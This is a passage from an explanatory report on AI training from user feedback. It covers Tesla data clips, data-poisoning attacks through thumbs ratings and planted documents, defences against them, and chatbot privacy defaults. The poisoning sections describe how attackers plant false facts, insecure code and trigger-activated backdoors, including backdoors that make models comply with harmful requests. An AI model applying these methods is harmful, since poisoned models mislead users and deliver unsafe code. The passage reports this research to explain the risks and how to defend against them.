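The outcome of the rejected action is missing here too. If the driver brakes, nobody knows whether the car would have braked half a second later. A developer can replay the scene in a simulator, but has to guess how the other drivers would have reacted.

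Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice* describes two kinds of camera recording that a car can send to the company. After a serious event such as a collision or an airbag deployment, the car automatically captures a clip of up to 30 seconds, which Tesla links to the vehicle identification number. "Fleet learning" clips, which Tesla uses to improve its self-driving software, come from the external cameras and are also limited to 30 seconds. Tesla says it doesn't link them to the owner or the car. The notice doesn't list a takeover by the driver as a trigger for either kind, so an owner can't tell from it whether a takeover without a crash would be sent to Tesla as a fleet learning clip. It also doesn't explain who reviews the clips.

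Even a clip of a takeover might not show why the driver took over, because the external cameras don't film the driver. Sharing cabin camera data requires a separate choice.

Owners must opt in to fleet learning and can change the data-sharing setting on the car's touchscreen, while Tesla decides what to do with the clips it receives. Mozilla Foundation researchers complained that they couldn't tell how clearly Tesla explains what owners are agreeing to, and that Tesla didn't answer their questions. The terms have also varied by product. Electrek (2021) reported that Tesla required people who enabled a test version of Full Self-Driving that year to accept the collection of images linked to their car, and that the company had previously kept such footage anonymous.

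Refusing to share camera clips is much easier than refusing all data collection. To stop the collection of ordinary vehicle data, an owner must ask Tesla to disconnect the car, which Tesla warns may lead to "reduced functionality, serious damage, or inoperability". The sharing setting applies to the car, so someone who borrows it may drive under the owner's choice, and the people its external cameras film have no choice.

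## Deliberately false feedback: the MIT poisoning experiment

Many of the ratings, edits and overrides discussed so far can mislead a model even though people gave them in good faith. Someone can also give false feedback on purpose to change what a model tells everyone else. This is a form of data poisoning, which means adding false or harmful examples to training data to change a model's behavior. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hilel, Andreas and colleagues tested whether a single user could do this with only prompts and thumbs ratings. Three of the four researchers worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the fourth at IBM.

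### What the attacker can do

The attacker in the experiment has the same access as any other chatbot user. They can approve or reject the model's answers, but they can't write those answers or add anything directly to the training data.

The attack gets around this with a prompt that makes the model about equally likely to give a true statement or a false one. The attacker then gives the false statement a thumbs-up or the true one a thumbs-down. When the developer later trains on these ratings, the model becomes more likely to make the false statement, even to people who ask a plain question about the subject.

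The balance between the two statements matters. If the model almost never produced the false one, the attacker would rarely have anything to approve. If the prompt made the model produce it almost every time, a thumbs-up could barely raise its probability.

The researchers trained mainly with a method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single rated answers and doesn't need preference pairs. For an answer with a thumbs-up, training tries to increase

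sigmoid(β(r − z))

where β is a constant and βr is the score that Direct Preference Optimization also gives an answer. The baseline z measures how far the model has moved from the starting model overall. For a thumbs-down, the sign inside the sigmoid is reversed. A thumbs-up therefore rewards the model for making that answer more probable than it was at the start, whether or not the answer is true.

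The researchers ran their main experiments on Zephyr-7B, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, and repeated some of them on Qwen 2.5-7B for a later revision of the paper. They mixed the false ratings with ordinary ones from a public dataset, which stood in for feedback from honest users.

### False facts, false news and insecure code

Hilel and colleagues measured success mostly with multiple-choice questions. Each question paired a healthy answer with a poisoned one, and the researchers counted how often the trained model assigned the poisoned answer a higher probability.

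The researchers tried to plant three kinds of content. The first was an invented animal called a wag. The second was false financial news, such as a one-day 9% fall in the S&P 500. The third was Python code that contacts a cryptocurrency exchange without checking the server's security certificate, which could let an eavesdropper intercept the data.

| Planted content | False ratings | Ordinary ratings | Poisoned answer preferred without false ratings | Poisoned answer preferred with them |
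|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 51% to 65% |
| Financial news | 1,000 | 2,000 | 27% | 85% |
| Financial news | 1,000 | 10,000 | 32% | 73% |
| Insecure code | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0% to 3% | 53% |

The result for the animal was 65% when the attacker's prompt also included the plain question and 51% when it didn't. In a separate test where the attacker could also write the answers, the figure rose to 97%. An ordinary user can therefore do harm, though less than someone who can edit the dataset. The model's score on a short general knowledge test stayed at about 60%, so a developer relying on such tests would not have noticed the attack.

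According to the paper, a few hundred false ratings are enough to change a model's behaviour. That matches the results for the invented animal and some of the news tests, but the code result in the table took 2,000 false ratings out of 5,000.

A model with no preference between two answers would choose the poisoned one half the time, so a score of 51% means that the model no longer favoured the healthy answer. It doesn't mean that half of all users who asked about wags would be told about a jungle animal.

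The revised version of the paper tested this by letting the model answer freely. The false facts and news mostly failed to appear, with a success rate of only 16% even when 5,000 of 10,000 training examples were poisoned. The success rate for insecure code was 60%. The code result is also more reliable, because the researchers could search the code for the unsafe setting, while an AI judge had to decide whether prose showed signs of poisoning. Code may be easier to poison because the unsafe version differs from the safe one by a single setting, whereas a false news story requires a whole sentence that the model would otherwise be very unlikely to write.

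The training method made a difference too. The revised *LLM Hypnosis*, listed for the 2026 ICLR conference, says in its abstract that the effects persist under both KTO and Direct Preference Optimization. The reported figures for Direct Preference Optimization, however, are only 11% and 5%.

### How closely the experiment resembles a commercial chatbot

OpenAI also used thumbs ratings to train its April 2025 update, but combined them with other reward signals, including some for correctness. The MIT experiment had no other training signal that could counteract a false rating. Companies disclose little about how they filter ratings. Hilel and colleagues told major providers about the attack but could not test the providers' safeguards, and they acknowledge that existing filters may already stop it.

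The number of ratings also differs. At one a minute, a person could produce the 200 false ratings about wags in under four hours. An attacker who needed the same 10% share of a million ratings would have to produce 100,000, which would take about ten weeks of nonstop work.

The news results suggest that the number of false ratings matters more than their share, at least at this scale. Increasing the ordinary ratings from 2,000 to 10,000 cut the attacker's share from 33% to 9% but lowered the success rate only from 85% to 73%. The same may not hold for a million ratings, 100 times as many as the researchers used.

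### Thirty votes on an obscure subject

The ordinary ratings probably gave so little protection because they were about other things. None of them contradicted the false headlines.

Suppose a chatbot's developer collects a million ratings, of which only 40 concern a small hotel. Ten come from honest guests and 30 from a rival who wants the chatbot to say that the hotel has bedbugs. The rival's ratings would hardly affect an overall average, because they are only 0.003% of the total, but they make up 75% of the ratings about the hotel.

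Under the usual formula for preference pairs, the effect of votes for a false answer depends on their share of the comparisons. If 30 of 40 comparisons favour the false answer over the true one, the best-fitting scores put the false answer ahead by ln(30/10), or about 1.1. For a famous hotel with 10,000 comparisons, the same 30 votes leave the false answer behind by ln(9,970/30), or about 5.8.

This overstates the danger somewhat, because a reward model doesn't keep a separate score for each hotel. It may have learned from other subjects that people dislike unsupported accusations, which would lower its score for the claim about bedbugs. The developer may also train on only a sample of the ratings. If it uses one in a hundred, the rival would need 3,000 votes, rather than 30, to get an average of 30 into the training data. But sampling doesn't change the rival's expected share of the ratings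 about the hotel, because it removes honest votes at the same rate.

Privacy rules can also affect the balance, because cautious users may avoid a button that shares their whole conversation. If five of the ten honest guests avoid it, the rival's share rises from 75% to 86%.

Few people see a false claim about an obscure subject, such as a little-known hotel or plumber, but those who do are often deciding whether to book or hire. They may also know too little to recognize that the claim is false.

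### Other ways to poison a model

Before the MIT experiment, researchers had shown that false preferences could change a model, but they usually gave the attacker more power. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) let the attacker add preference pairs containing specially written answers that praised or criticised a target such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees. The false pairs amounted to 1% to 5% of the original data. The attack succeeded for 18 of the 24 combinations of target and opinion, and praise was easier to plant than criticism. In the most extreme cases, the model praised the target in at least 95% of its answers, even when the question had nothing to do with it, which would probably be too conspicuous for an attacker's purposes.

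Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, had also described poisoning through the prompts of ordinary users.

False preferences change some models much more than others. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) poisoned 3% of a preference dataset so that models would mention a chosen name, such as Tesla, whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. Behaviour that appears only after such a trigger is called a backdoor. Across 22 models, the average rise in mentions ranged from less than 1 percentage point to 82, and larger models weren't reliably safer. The MIT results for two small models are weak evidence of how a particular commercial model would respond.

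Some recent attacks have been much less successful. In one experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the preference pairs were false and rewarded hostility to AI after a trigger. The backdoor worked 30% of the time in one model and 7% in another. The models had learned to rank the poisoned answers higher but often didn't write similar ones. Similarly, the MIT models chose false news in a multiple-choice test but rarely repeated it.

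The best-known finding about poisoning concerns documents rather than ratings. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at institutions including the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute added documents to pre-training text to teach models to write gibberish after a trigger. The attack worked with 250 documents on every model size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

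A thumbs-up is a much weaker tool than a planted document because the attacker can't choose the words, so this study doesn't show that 250 false ratings can corrupt any chatbot. Souly and colleagues also found that in fine-tuning, which is one way to train on users' edits, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Edits, whose wording an attacker can choose, may therefore need stricter checks than ratings.

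Later training can weaken the effect of poisoned pre-training text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested false claims planted in public discussions. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Protesters who want to sabotage AI also target pre-training data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a growing online movement that wants to feed misleading material to future models.

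A backdoor may remain in a model after it seems to have gone. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor during fine-tuning that made models comply with harmful requests. Training on clean preferences then reduced its success rate to almost zero, but when they also falsified some of the preferences, the backdoor came back. In the version of the experiment with a reward model, poisoning either stage alone had almost no effect, but poisoning both worked. A developer that tests its edits and its ratings separately could therefore conclude that each is safe and still end up with a poisoned model.

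### Attacks on real products

No attack on a major chatbot through user ratings appears to have been publicly documented. This is weak evidence of safety, because a successful attack on an obscure subject might go unnoticed and a company that found one might not announce it.

Spammers have tried something very similar on Gmail, which learns partly from users' reports. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how some of the most advanced groups reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to shift the filter in their favour. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push down CNN's app in the Apple and Google app stores. Bursztein, who worked on protecting Google's products from abuse, advises developers to assume that people will turn any feedback mechanism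 against legitimate users.

Companies also have a commercial reason to falsify votes about AI models. Public leaderboards rank models by asking visitors to choose between two anonymous answers, and turn the votes into scores with the same formula that reward models use. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated attacks on about 100,000 real votes from one such site, LMArena. Fewer than 2,000 false votes lifted many models by two or three places. Votes on pairs that didn't include the favoured model helped too, because they lowered its rivals' scores. Hiding the models' names gave limited protection, since the researchers could identify open models from their answers with more than 80% precision.

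### Defences that track who is rating

The simplest defence is to limit how much one account can contribute. Bursztein recommends capping the number of examples per user or giving less weight to users who report a lot. If a developer counted only three ratings per account on any one subject, the hotel's rival would need ten accounts to get 30 votes counted. A cap would also reduce the influence of heavy users whose ratings are honest but unrepresentative.

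But accounts are cheap, and according to Bursztein, such limits are a major reason for the black market in accounts and internet addresses. A developer can make fake accounts more expensive by requiring a phone number, a payment card or an identity document, but then all users have to give up some privacy, including the great majority who never rate an answer.

A developer could also use a judgment only when several independent people have made it. This is slow because so few people rate answers. Collecting five ratings on one subject would take about 830 answers at the Google programmers' rate, and 5,000 at the rate for hearts on Meta's chatbot. In practice, the developer would ignore all ratings about a small hotel, including those from honest guests as well as the rival's. The developer would also have to compare devices, internet addresses or habits to tell five people from one person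 with five accounts.

A delay before training gives staff time to notice a sudden burst of ratings and close the accounts behind it, but it conflicts with rapid updating, such as Cursor's five-hour cycle. It also conflicts with deleting or de-identifying data early, because a developer that catches a fake account needs to find that account's other ratings. Once Anthropic has unlinked feedback from a user's ID, for example, it can't easily trace a false rating to its source.

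Developers could reduce this conflict by keeping only a scrambled account number, the time and the subject during the delay, then deleting them after the checks. These details reveal much less than a whole conversation, but they still show what someone asked about. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that learn from feedback in words, calls for systems that verify where feedback came from and rate how far it can be trusted. Such systems could easily end up favouring people with long, identifiable histories over new users and those who share as little as possible.

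### Defences that check the data and the model

Developers can also look for false feedback without identifying the person who gave it. In the MIT attack, the user's prompt contains the false statement, so a filter could discard ratings on answers that mostly repeat the prompt. But the filter would also discard honest ratings from people who had asked the chatbot to correct or shorten their own text, and an attacker who knew about it could try to disguise the prompt.

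Human reviewers might recognise a disguised prompt, but they may not know whether a small hotel has bedbugs. They would also have to read private conversations. In Best-of-Venom, the false answers are hard to detect because they closely resemble the genuine ones.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a defence that doesn't require identifying false ratings. It responds to attacks like those in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), where the attacker reverses labels in an existing set of preference pairs. In the simple models Yang, Xu and Lai analyse, the effect of reversing a pair depends on how much its two answers differ, so the developer can calculate that effect before training. If the developer expects at most 300 false labels, it removes the 300 pairs whose reversal would do the most damage.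 Another version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

Even when nobody attacks, a developer using this method has to guess the number of false labels and loses honest pairs, possibly including some of the most instructive ones. The mathematical guarantees cover only simple models, although the researchers also ran preliminary tests on small neural networks. The defence assumes that the attacker reverses labels in a fixed dataset, whereas the MIT attacker adds new conversations.

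Regression tests can catch poison that gets past these filters if they cover the right subjects. Bursztein recommends testing every new version on a fixed set of examples it must handle correctly, and comparing the old and new versions on the same traffic. A general test wouldn't have caught the wag, and nobody can write a test for every small hotel. But a developer knows which subjects its recent ratings cover, so it could ask both versions plain questions about those subjects and have someone check any new claim. This would still miss a backdoor whose trigger the developer doesn't know.

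Using separate sources of data for different stages of training also helps. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to choose among a poisoned model's answers, it picked few that mentioned the target, except after the poison had spread to most of the answers. For tasks with a definite result, the developer can base the reward on an automatic check, such as running a program, instead of on votes that users could falsify. Sanderson and colleagues left one reinforcement learning method out of their experiments because they consider it robust to poisoned preferences. A security scanner could also reject code that skips the certificate check, however many users had approved it.

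The most direct response to the MIT experiment is to stop using ratings to teach the model facts. The developer could still use them to train tone and layout, by comparing two versions of an answer that made the same claims. A complaint about a factual error would go to a checker, who would look for a reliable source before anyone changed the training data. Honest corrections would take longer to reach the model, and some would be lost for lack of a source. But the hotel's rival would need evidence of bedbugs instead of 30 votes, and the developer wouldn't need to know any more about its users.

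Style and fact are sometimes hard to separate. People may prefer a shorter answer about a medicine because it leaves out the side effects, so the developer would have to check that both versions contain the same warnings before training on their choice.

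## Consumer chatbots: how the training defaults changed

On a personal account, a setting usually determines whether the company may train on the user's chats, and the company decides whether that setting is on or off by default. OpenAI has had it on by default since introducing it in ChatGPT in 2023, while Anthropic had it off by default until 2025.

### Anthropic's pop-up

In its old privacy policy, Anthropic promised not to train on consumers' messages to Claude or on Claude's answers. It made exceptions for chats flagged for safety review, chats that users reported (for example through the feedback buttons), and chats from users who had explicitly opted in.

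On 28 August 2025 Anthropic announced new terms for people on its Free, Pro and Max plans. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the terms as giving users "the choice to allow their data to be used" to improve Claude. New users choose when they sign up, while existing users got a pop-up. *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* (The Verge, 2025) describes the pop-up as having large letters announcing the updated terms and a big black "Accept" button. Below the button, smaller print about training appeared next to a switch already set to On. Anyone who clicked "Accept" without touching the switch agreed to let Anthropic train on their chats.

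Users at first had until 28 September to decide, according to heise's *Opt-out required*. Anthropic later moved the deadline to 8 October. After that, users had to make a selection to keep using Claude.

*Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes the same change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Wheeler wrote it for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms. Anthropic's description is accurate, since the company showed people the question and let them refuse, but Wheeler's is more informative because it covers what happens to people who don't read the small print.

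A default setting can matter more than what users want. Suppose that 30% of users notice the setting and half of those are happy to allow training. Anthropic may then train on the chats of 85% of users if the setting starts on (the 70% who didn't notice it and the 15% who noticed and agreed), but only 15% if it starts off. Users' opinions are the same in both cases, so a high share of users leaving the setting on would be poor evidence that they approve.

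Anthropic could have avoided this fairly easily by showing two equal buttons with neither preselected, since it was already going to interrupt every existing user and require an answer by October. Still, the pop-up gave people more information than a setting they would have to find themselves.

Under the new terms, Anthropic also keeps chats for five years instead of 30 days if the user allows training. According to heise, the company explained that the models it was releasing in 2025 had begun development 18 to 24 months earlier, and that it expected consistent data over longer periods to make models more stable and predictable. Those development times explain why 30 days is too short for training, but five years is two and a half times as long as even a 24-month development period.

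Anthropic told people who refuse training that its existing 30-day period would continue to apply to them. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, this is the time it takes to erase a chat after the user deletes it. A chat that the user leaves in their history apparently stays on Anthropic's systems.

In July 2024, Anthropic kept data attached to a rating or bug report for ten years. It now keeps that data for five.

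Anthropic excludes some material from training even when the switch is on. It doesn't train future models on chats the user has deleted, and it doesn't use chats in incognito, Claude's private mode, to improve Claude. It also excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive. If Claude opens a tenancy agreement stored there, the file is excluded, but a paragraph that the user pastes into the chat may be used. Anthropic may use the whole conversation, so a summary in which Claude repeats the rent and the landlord's name isn't clearly excluded. Anthropic may also use data from Claude for Chrome, which works in the user's browser.

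The terms cover "new or resumed" chats, so chats from before the change are not used for training unless the user resumes them. Sending one more message in a conversation from 2024 could make the whole conversation available for training.

The choice was still in place in 2026. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists revisions up to 8 July 2026, on topics such as health apps, identity checks and research studies, and none of them changed the training setting. Users who turn the setting off now also stop Anthropic from using their earlier chats in future training, but this doesn't affect models it has already trained or is training. OpenAI promises only to exclude new conversations.

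### How OpenAI's switch developed

OpenAI changed the default for business customers first. In March 2023 it began requiring them to opt in before it trained on data their software sent to its models, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Will No Longer Use Customer Data To Train Its Models*.

The following month, OpenAI gave consumers a switch that turned off training and chat history together, so people who refused training could no longer go back to their new conversations, as Roth reported for The Verge. OpenAI still stored those conversations for up to 30 days to look for abuse. The switch did not affect chats that people had already saved.

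At some point, people could opt out of training and keep their chat history only by filing a request through OpenAI's privacy portal. Beebom's *OpenAI Finally Relents*, which covered OpenAI's later decision to separate the two settings, reported that the company didn't promote this option. By June 2024, OpenAI was telling free and Plus users that they could easily control training in their settings.

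Li (2025), in *ChatGPT forces users to compromise on privacy*, complained that ChatGPT's opt-outs gave users privacy only with reduced functions, and that the more flexible control was hard to find. The first complaint fits the 2023 switch better than the present one, which doesn't affect chat history. It still partly applies to temporary chats, which OpenAI neither trains on nor saves to the user's history.

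As of November 2026, the setting, called "Improve the model for everyone", is on by default for both free and paid personal accounts (Free, Plus and Pro). According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, archiving or locking a chat doesn't keep it out of training, and saving a temporary chat turns it into an ordinary one.

A court has also overridden OpenAI's promises about deletion. In 2025 a judge in a lawsuit brought by *The New York Times* ordered the company to preserve all of ChatGPT's output, even from private chats, as potential evidence. Willison (2025) noted that an order of 9 October lifted this requirement for future chats. OpenAI still had to keep data from accounts that the newspaper had flagged, and the logs it had already saved remained accessible for the lawsuit. The original order was about evidence, not training, but it shows that a company can't guarantee when it will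 delete data.

### Six companies' policies compared

Stanford University researchers King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*. They examined what Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI told their chatbot users. They started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed the links, and opened an account with each chatbot to see what else it showed new users. This gave them 28 documents, which they coded by hand, mostly against the principles of California's consumer privacy law. A second team member checked each person's coding. The sample didn't include xAI's Grok.

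King and colleagues concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. They counted Anthropic because of a change it announced before they published. Business customers typically had the opposite default, and the researchers call this difference a two-tiered system. They also found the rules hard to piece together. OpenAI spread its rules over at least six documents, and nearly every company left some practices out of its main policy and described them elsewhere.

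The evidence is stronger for some companies than for others. Amazon's written policies didn't mention training on chats, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot. They also concluded that four of the six companies appeared to train on children's chats. Google did so only if the teenager opted in, and the researchers inferred that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI did so because none of them said it excluded those chats. The paper is also inconsistent in places. For example, the text reports no clear way to opt out at Google, but the summary table lists one.

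A study of policies can't show what companies do with the data. King told ABC News (*AI chatbots and privacy*, 2026) that outsiders don't know what developers remove from chats before training on them.

The six companies differed more in the details than in the default. Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months unless the user chose three or 36. If a human reviewer had read a chat, Google kept it for three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user had chosen three months. Google asked users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

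Microsoft set the clearest limits for its consumer chatbot, Copilot. It excluded the contents of uploaded files, blurred faces in images, and said it removed names, phone numbers, addresses and other identifying details before training. But it also trained on data from its search engine Bing, its news site MSN, and people's interactions with its advertisements.

Meta gave users of Meta AI no clear way to opt out of training. It also trained on posts, photos and captions from its other products, but not on private messages.

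In May 2025 Microsoft was the only one of the six whose policies described removing specific personal details from chats. That August, Anthropic wrote that it used automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data, and OpenAI (2025) described Privacy Filter, a model that masks names, phone numbers and similar details in training data. OpenAI advertised the filter's "state-of-the-art precision". In the technical sense, precision is the share of masked details that are personal, so a filter can have high precision and still miss many personal details. Masking also helps little when the events described identify someone, as in a complaint about the only dentist in a named village.

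The date in the table's first column applies to the whole row unless a cell gives a different date. The rows for Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI, and the cells dated May 2025, are based on King and colleagues' reading of the policies, which the companies may have since changed.

| Chatbot and date | Default | Kept out of training | How long the company keeps chats | Human review for training | Under-18s |
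|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, August 2026 | On, with an opt-out | Incognito chats, deleted chats, raw content from connected services | Up to 5 years if training is on; deleted chats up to 30 days | Not specified (May 2025) | No accounts (May 2025) |
| ChatGPT, November 2026 | On, with an opt-out | Temporary chats | Indefinitely (May 2025); temporary chats up to 30 days | Yes (May 2025) | Accounts from 13; a parent may manage training on a linked teen account |
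| Gemini, May 2025 | On; opt-out unclear | Temporary chats | 18 months unless changed; reviewed chats 3 years | Yes | Trains on ages 13 to 18 only if they opt in |
| Copilot, May 2025 | On, with an opt-out | Contents of uploaded files | Not indefinitely | Not specified | No training on signed-in users under 18 |
| Meta AI, May 2025 | On, with no clear opt-out | Private messages on Meta's other products | As long as Meta needs them | Not specified | Accounts from 13; no exclusion stated |

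In late September 2026, most major chatbots still used consumer conversations for training by default, according to *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026). ABC News reported the same month that the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all said they trained on chats.

### Chats that an opt-out doesn't protect

OpenAI and Anthropic can still train on some chats after a user opts out. Users are most likely to trigger an exception by rating a response. For example, if a user who has opted out chats for an hour about a divorce and gives one response a thumbs-down for a wrong date, OpenAI can train on the entire conversation.

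Users could easily miss this rule. OpenAI states it on a help page called *How your data is used to improve model performance*, but in March 2026 the company's website also had a policy page with the same title that explained how to opt out without mentioning the exception for rated answers.

A developer can't interpret a thumbs-down without the answer it refers to, but it doesn't always need the whole conversation before that answer. OpenAI could collect only the question and the rated answer, and ask before taking the rest. It could also hide the rating buttons from people who have opted out, much as Anthropic lets its business customers remove them for their staff.

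Anthropic's rule for rated chats is similar, though the company promises not to combine the feedback with the user's other conversations. Both companies exclude temporary or incognito chats from training but allow training on any rated conversation, and neither explains in its help pages which rule applies when someone rates an answer in a temporary or incognito chat.

Anthropic's exception for chats that its safety systems flag is narrower, because it covers only work on enforcing the company's rules. But it can also apply to people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose one chat in 1,000 breaks the rules, and the system flags 90% of those and 1% of harmless chats. Out of 100,000 chats, it would flag 90 that break the rules and 999 that don't, so about 92% of the flagged chats would be harmless. Anthropic hasn't given such figures, but it says it wants more data partly so that it can flag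 fewer harmless conversations.

Both exceptions existed before the 2025 change, so an Anthropic user who refuses training today is in much the same position as one who did nothing before it.

OpenAI may train on the Daybreak sessions of people who get special access to its models for sensitive work, through programmes such as Daybreak Blue, even if they have opted out. It says this helps it strengthen safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. That is reasonable given the risks of the work, but it means security researchers can't keep what may be their most confidential chats out of training unless they give up the special access.

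ChatGPT's voice mode has a separate training control, and so does Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The Codex setting covers training on the user's full coding environment, which can include much more than the conversation. Neither the main switch nor a request through the privacy portal changes this setting.

### Reports that the switch turned itself back on

In September 2026 some ChatGPT users reported that they had opted out of training and later found it switched on again. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) collected their accounts, mostly from a discussion on the forum Hacker News on 9 and 10 September. The user who started the discussion had made a note of when they turned the setting off. Another had turned it off the week before, and a third found it on after resubscribing and updating the app. Others, several of them in the EU, said theirs had stayed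 off for months or years.

An OpenAI employee replied in the discussion that the company takes "painstaking care" over privacy and goes well beyond what the law requires, but didn't explain the reports. OpenAI responded more firmly to a different complaint from the developer Edoardo Contente, who had argued that offering both an in-app switch and a privacy portal form made it look as if one opt-out might not be enough. Thomas Sottiaux of OpenAI called this "flatly false" and said that the company respects either one. He didn't say in that reply whether the switch turns itself back on.

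The reports don't establish that OpenAI reset anyone's choice. People misremember settings, and those with a problem are more likely to join the discussion. Some may also have been looking at a different switch. If someone opts out without signing in, ChatGPT saves the choice only in that browser, so they would find training on in another browser. That wouldn't explain why a signed-in user's setting changed after an update or a new subscription, but a software fault could. OpenAI could settle individual cases if it logged every change to the setting and whether the user or the software made it. A worried user can opt out both in the app and through the portal. If the two really are independent, the portal request should still count after the app's switch has reset.

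The reports came just after a dispute that had made people check their settings more carefully. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had been working on closely related problems, and Buckmaster asked whether their private work in Codex could have played a part. OpenAI said it hadn't accessed their data while looking for the proof. But Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI also said "while unlikely, we cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use had helped improve its models.

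That month another mathematician, Andreas Thom, accused OpenAI of misleading him about whether his ChatGPT sessions had contributed to a different result, according to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest*.

Neither complaint shows that OpenAI trained on the chats of someone who had opted out. Buckmaster's case does show that de-identification can make it harder to check whether a company kept its word, because once the company has separated chats from accounts, it may be unable to tell a user whether it trained on theirs. De-identification also does little for a researcher who cares less about staying anonymous than about keeping an unpublished idea from a competitor.

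### Arguments over the default

The companies defend training by default mainly by arguing that it makes models better for everyone. Anthropic expects users' data to make Claude better at coding, analysis and reasoning. OpenAI says that training on people's content helps its models solve users' specific problems and improves the models' general abilities and safety. *Anthropic users face a new choice* (Loizos, 2025) reports that Anthropic, when asked what had prompted its change, referred to its announcement. heise attributed the decision to competition, noting that Anthropic had until then stood out by not training on consumers' chats.

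Experiments support the claim that developers can learn from users' chats, but they don't show that developers need nearly everyone's. Kleine Buening and colleagues improved a small model with 14,000 conversations, and the results depended a good deal on which conversations they used. ChatGPT had about 700 million users in August 2025. If one in 20 had opted in, OpenAI could have trained on the chats of about 35 million people.

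A better argument for the default is that volunteers may not be typical. Microsoft argues similarly that its models need varied conversations to serve people who speak regional languages or have different cultural references. If speakers of a small language rarely volunteer, the model may stay bad at that language even with 35 million people's chats. A default of On reduces this problem, although the people who opt out may not be typical either. Companies could also reduce it by asking everyone, without a preselected answer, or by recruiting speakers of languages missing from the data.

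Anthropic's other argument for the default is that more data makes its systems better at detecting harmful content such as scams. But scammers are unlikely to opt in and can easily opt out, so either default is a poor way to collect examples from them. The exception for flagged chats exists for this reason, and Anthropic had it even when it didn't train on ordinary chats. A classifier also has to learn from harmless chats, including ones that look suspicious, and the exception supplies the suspicious-looking ones when the system flags them by mistake. The need to detect abuse therefore justifies a narrow exception better than it justifies training on everyone's chats by default.

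King and colleagues want policymakers to require opt-in. They argue that most people leave defaults alone, so not opting out is poor evidence of consent, especially since chats can reveal far more than a search query. Someone might tell a chatbot how they caught an illness as well as which illness it is. The researchers also object to the name "Improve the model for everyone", which they think makes people feel guilty about refusing. That is plausible, but they didn't test whether a neutral name would lead more people to opt out.

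The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data. Every company in the study that mentioned the regulation relied on legitimate interest instead of consent. Wheeler found that Anthropic defined one such interest as ensuring that AI "has a positive impact on society". That aim is so broad that it would cover almost any kind of training.

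The best evidence that opt-in is workable is that Anthropic had become one of the leading developers before it began training on consumers' chats by default. The chats may still have been valuable to it, and a company that forgoes them may fall behind rivals that don't. A law requiring opt-in would at least remove that disadvantage among the companies it covers.

Requiring users to opt in would not protect the people they write about, such as Ruth's father, so King and colleagues also recommend that companies filter personal details out of chats and uploaded files by default, whether or not the user has opted in.

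King and colleagues want a firm rule that training must be off by default for children. Google and Microsoft already met that standard for teenagers in 2025, according to the policies the researchers read. Anthropic doesn't accept users under 18, but it didn't check ages at sign-up when the researchers studied it, so a teenager who gave a false age would have had the adult default. Since July 2026, Anthropic may ask people to confirm their age under its privacy policy, which could close this gap but would require some users to hand over more personal data.

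## GitHub and Atlassian: when an account holder or employer decides

People who use a personal chatbot account usually control its training setting themselves, but at work one person's setting often covers what other people wrote. A programmer can allow training on code that belongs to an employer, and an administrator can allow it on documents by thousands of colleagues. In 2026 two makers of workplace software, GitHub and Atlassian, began training on customers' data by default. GitHub left the choice to individual account holders, while Atlassian gave it to administrators and limited their options according to subscription plan.

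### What GitHub collects from Copilot users

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts software projects. Its assistant, Copilot, suggests code and answers questions about it. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained its models on interaction data from Copilot's three individual plans (Free, Pro and Pro+) unless the user opts out. Users who had already refused to let GitHub collect this data for product improvement stayed opted out.

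The data that GitHub may collect includes:

- prompts, and the code that Copilot reads along with them
- code around the cursor, comments and documentation
- suggestions the programmer accepted or changed
- file names, the structure of the repository (the store of a project's files and their history), and how the programmer moves around it
- use of chat and other features, and thumbs ratings

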